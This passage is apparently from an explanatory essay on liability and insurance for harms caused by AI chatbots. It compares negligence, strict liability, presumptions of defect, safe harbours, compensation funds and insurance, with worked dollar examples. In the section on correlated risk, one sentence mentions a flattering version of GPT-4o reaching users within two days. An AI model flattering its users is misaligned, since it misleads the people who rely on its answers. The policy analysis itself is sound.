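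Another approach is to compare rates of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task, weighted by how much of the task each does. Suppose human advisers cause 30 serious harms per million answers and AI systems cause ten. If each group gives half the answers, the average is 20, and a chatbot that causes 12 passes. Once AI systems give 90% of the answers, the average falls to 12, and the same chatbot fails. The test suits language models because providers can measure rates of harm, but the provider of a chatbot that passes pays nothing to the people it injures.

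### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson wants no special law for AI. He warns that legislators who react to a new machine tend to write details into law that soon look absurd. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. General principles last longer. In 1983, a Georgia court needed only ordinary libel law to handle a case against a phone book that had accidentally printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

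Dickinson lists several existing options for AI accidents in which nobody can identify the fault. Courts could leave the loss with the injured person or apply the strict rule for manufacturing defects to physical injuries. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The classic case is a barrel of flour that falls from a merchant's window onto a passer-by.

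*Res ipsa loquitur* helps plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of negligence, but it fits hallucinations badly because carefully developed models also hallucinate. It would work better if a pharmacy's chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose and the plaintiff could show that properly tested pharmacy chatbots almost never do this.

Dickinson is right that courts have enough tools, but the tools lead to opposite results. The 12 injured people get nothing under one option and $12 million under another, and he deliberately doesn't choose between them. He suggests in a footnote that private insurance is more efficient than no-fault liability. Insurance works fairly well for hospital bills, which many people have already insured. Few accountants have insurance against false accusations by a chatbot, and if they bought it, their premiums would give the provider no reason to improve its model.

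### Between fault and strict liability

The table shows who would bear the $12 million if the provider has taken all reasonable care.

| Rule | Who bears the $12 million |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The 12 injured people |
| Strict liability | The provider, and its customers through higher prices |
| Presumption of defect | The provider, except where it proves that its design was reasonable |
| Safe harbour | The 12 injured people |
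| Compensation fund | All providers and their customers, through a levy |
| Compulsory insurance with a negligence rule | The 12 injured people |
| Compulsory insurance with strict liability | The insurer, from the premiums that providers pay |

A presumption of defect, Hilbert's remedy for opaque models, matters most when nobody can explain what happened. If the provider could prove that no better design was available in nine of the cases but had lost the records of the other three, it would pay $3 million for those three. The presumption gives providers a good reason to keep logs and test results, but it doesn't help people whose injuries the provider can prove were unavoidable.

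A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Weil criticises a letter in which Anthropic, commenting on a California bill, suggested a rule with a similar effect for catastrophes. A developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. Such rules give companies certainty, which small ones need most. But a standard can only list precautions somebody has already thought of, and it may go out of date. If the standard omitted the $2 million safeguard in the example, a provider could drop that safeguard without legal risk, and 20 people would suffer harm instead of 12.

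Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a maximum rate of harmful answers in real use instead of a list of precautions. The provider would then have to deal with new kinds of failure too, if its graders recognised them. Somebody independent would have to check the count, because the provider would benefit from a low one.

A fund would pay injured people whether or not anyone was careless. Congress set up such a fund for vaccine injuries in 1986, after the vaccine lawsuits, and a tax on each dose pays for it. Hilbert reports that about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The fund can therefore compensate people whose cases might fail in court for lack of proof. In return, manufacturers got extensive protection from lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims that a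 vaccine's design was defective.

Chatbots are harder to fit into such a scheme. A clinic records which vaccine a patient received and when, and the range of likely injuries is fairly small. A chatbot can harm people in many more ways. Anyone can also fake a screenshot of a conversation, so a fund would need access to providers' logs to check claims.

A flat levy would also charge careful and careless companies the same. Suppose one provider causes 12 harms and another of equal size causes 4, at $1 million each. A flat levy covering the total would charge each provider $8 million, twice the cost of the harm the safer one caused. A levy based on measured harm would charge them $12 million and $4 million. Hilbert would keep fault-based lawsuits alongside a fund, which would preserve some pressure on the careless company.

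### What insurance can add

Liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is liable. Under a negligence rule, a careful provider would owe the 12 injured people nothing, so compulsory insurance would not help them. Combined with strict liability, it would ensure that they were compensated even if the developer was small.

Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers counter this by charging riskier companies more, making companies pay part of each claim, inspecting their precautions and refusing to cover the worst risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), expects these measures to achieve little for small, frequent accidents involving a company's own customers, because market pressure and liability already work fairly well there. This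 conclusion is more credible because it goes against the interest of his employer, which would profit from a broad insurance requirement. But his account of the incentives relies mainly on economic theory, not on measurements of what AI companies spend on safety.

Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI risks. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140% more than the year before. In December 2025, Trout reported that brokers still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but he warned that this could change quickly. Verisk, which supplies policy wording to American insurers, wrote standard exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. By September, they were on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on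 thousands of CGL policies*).

One of these exclusions applies to bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. In a general liability policy, the last category includes libel and slander. If the directory's policy has this exclusion, its insurer will probably refuse to pay the accountant. The directory might also have trouble replacing the cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement among "admitted" products, which are sold by insurers licensed in the customer's state.

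Specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering cover for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI risks with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. Eight products publicly claimed to cover hallucinations, making them one of the most widely covered risks. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, so either limit would be high enough for the $12 million. But Leung, Zhang and colleagues relied largely on marketing material and regulatory filings, and they warn that the contracts may cover less. Their study also doesn't show how many claims the insurers have paid.

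Leung and colleagues consider hallucination insurable partly because each error is random. An insurer can work with a reasonably stable rate, as long as the losses are mostly independent.

Businesses that use the same model may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of them, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 and will rarely see more than 130. If they all depend on one model, a bad update could produce thousands of claims at once after years with almost none. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users within two days, which shows how fast such a fault can spread. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has warned that insurers can absorb a very large single loss but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues found no insurance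 product that covers this risk across many policyholders.

Nuclear power offers one model for pooling such losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must insure their reactors, and all of them contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's cover. The law also caps their total liability. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for making companies avoid disasters, because an operator saves nothing by preventing harm above the cap. He also says the cap and strict safety rules together almost entirely stifled nuclear power. That outcome is hard to use as evidence about liability, because the cap reduced what operators might have to pay while the rules raised their costs.

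Instead of a cap, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If 1,000 near misses happened for every catastrophe, courts could in principle make developers pay in advance for a disaster 1,000 times larger than any insurer could cover. If only ten happened, he thinks the threat of damages would probably be too weak. Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models become potentially more dangerous, according to an announcement of his talk by Harvard College (2026).

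Trout prefers a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the few largest AI developers. He would require them to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to insist on inspections. This is a promising way to cover losses too large for one company, but ordinary insurance and liability law would still handle a directory's false accusation.
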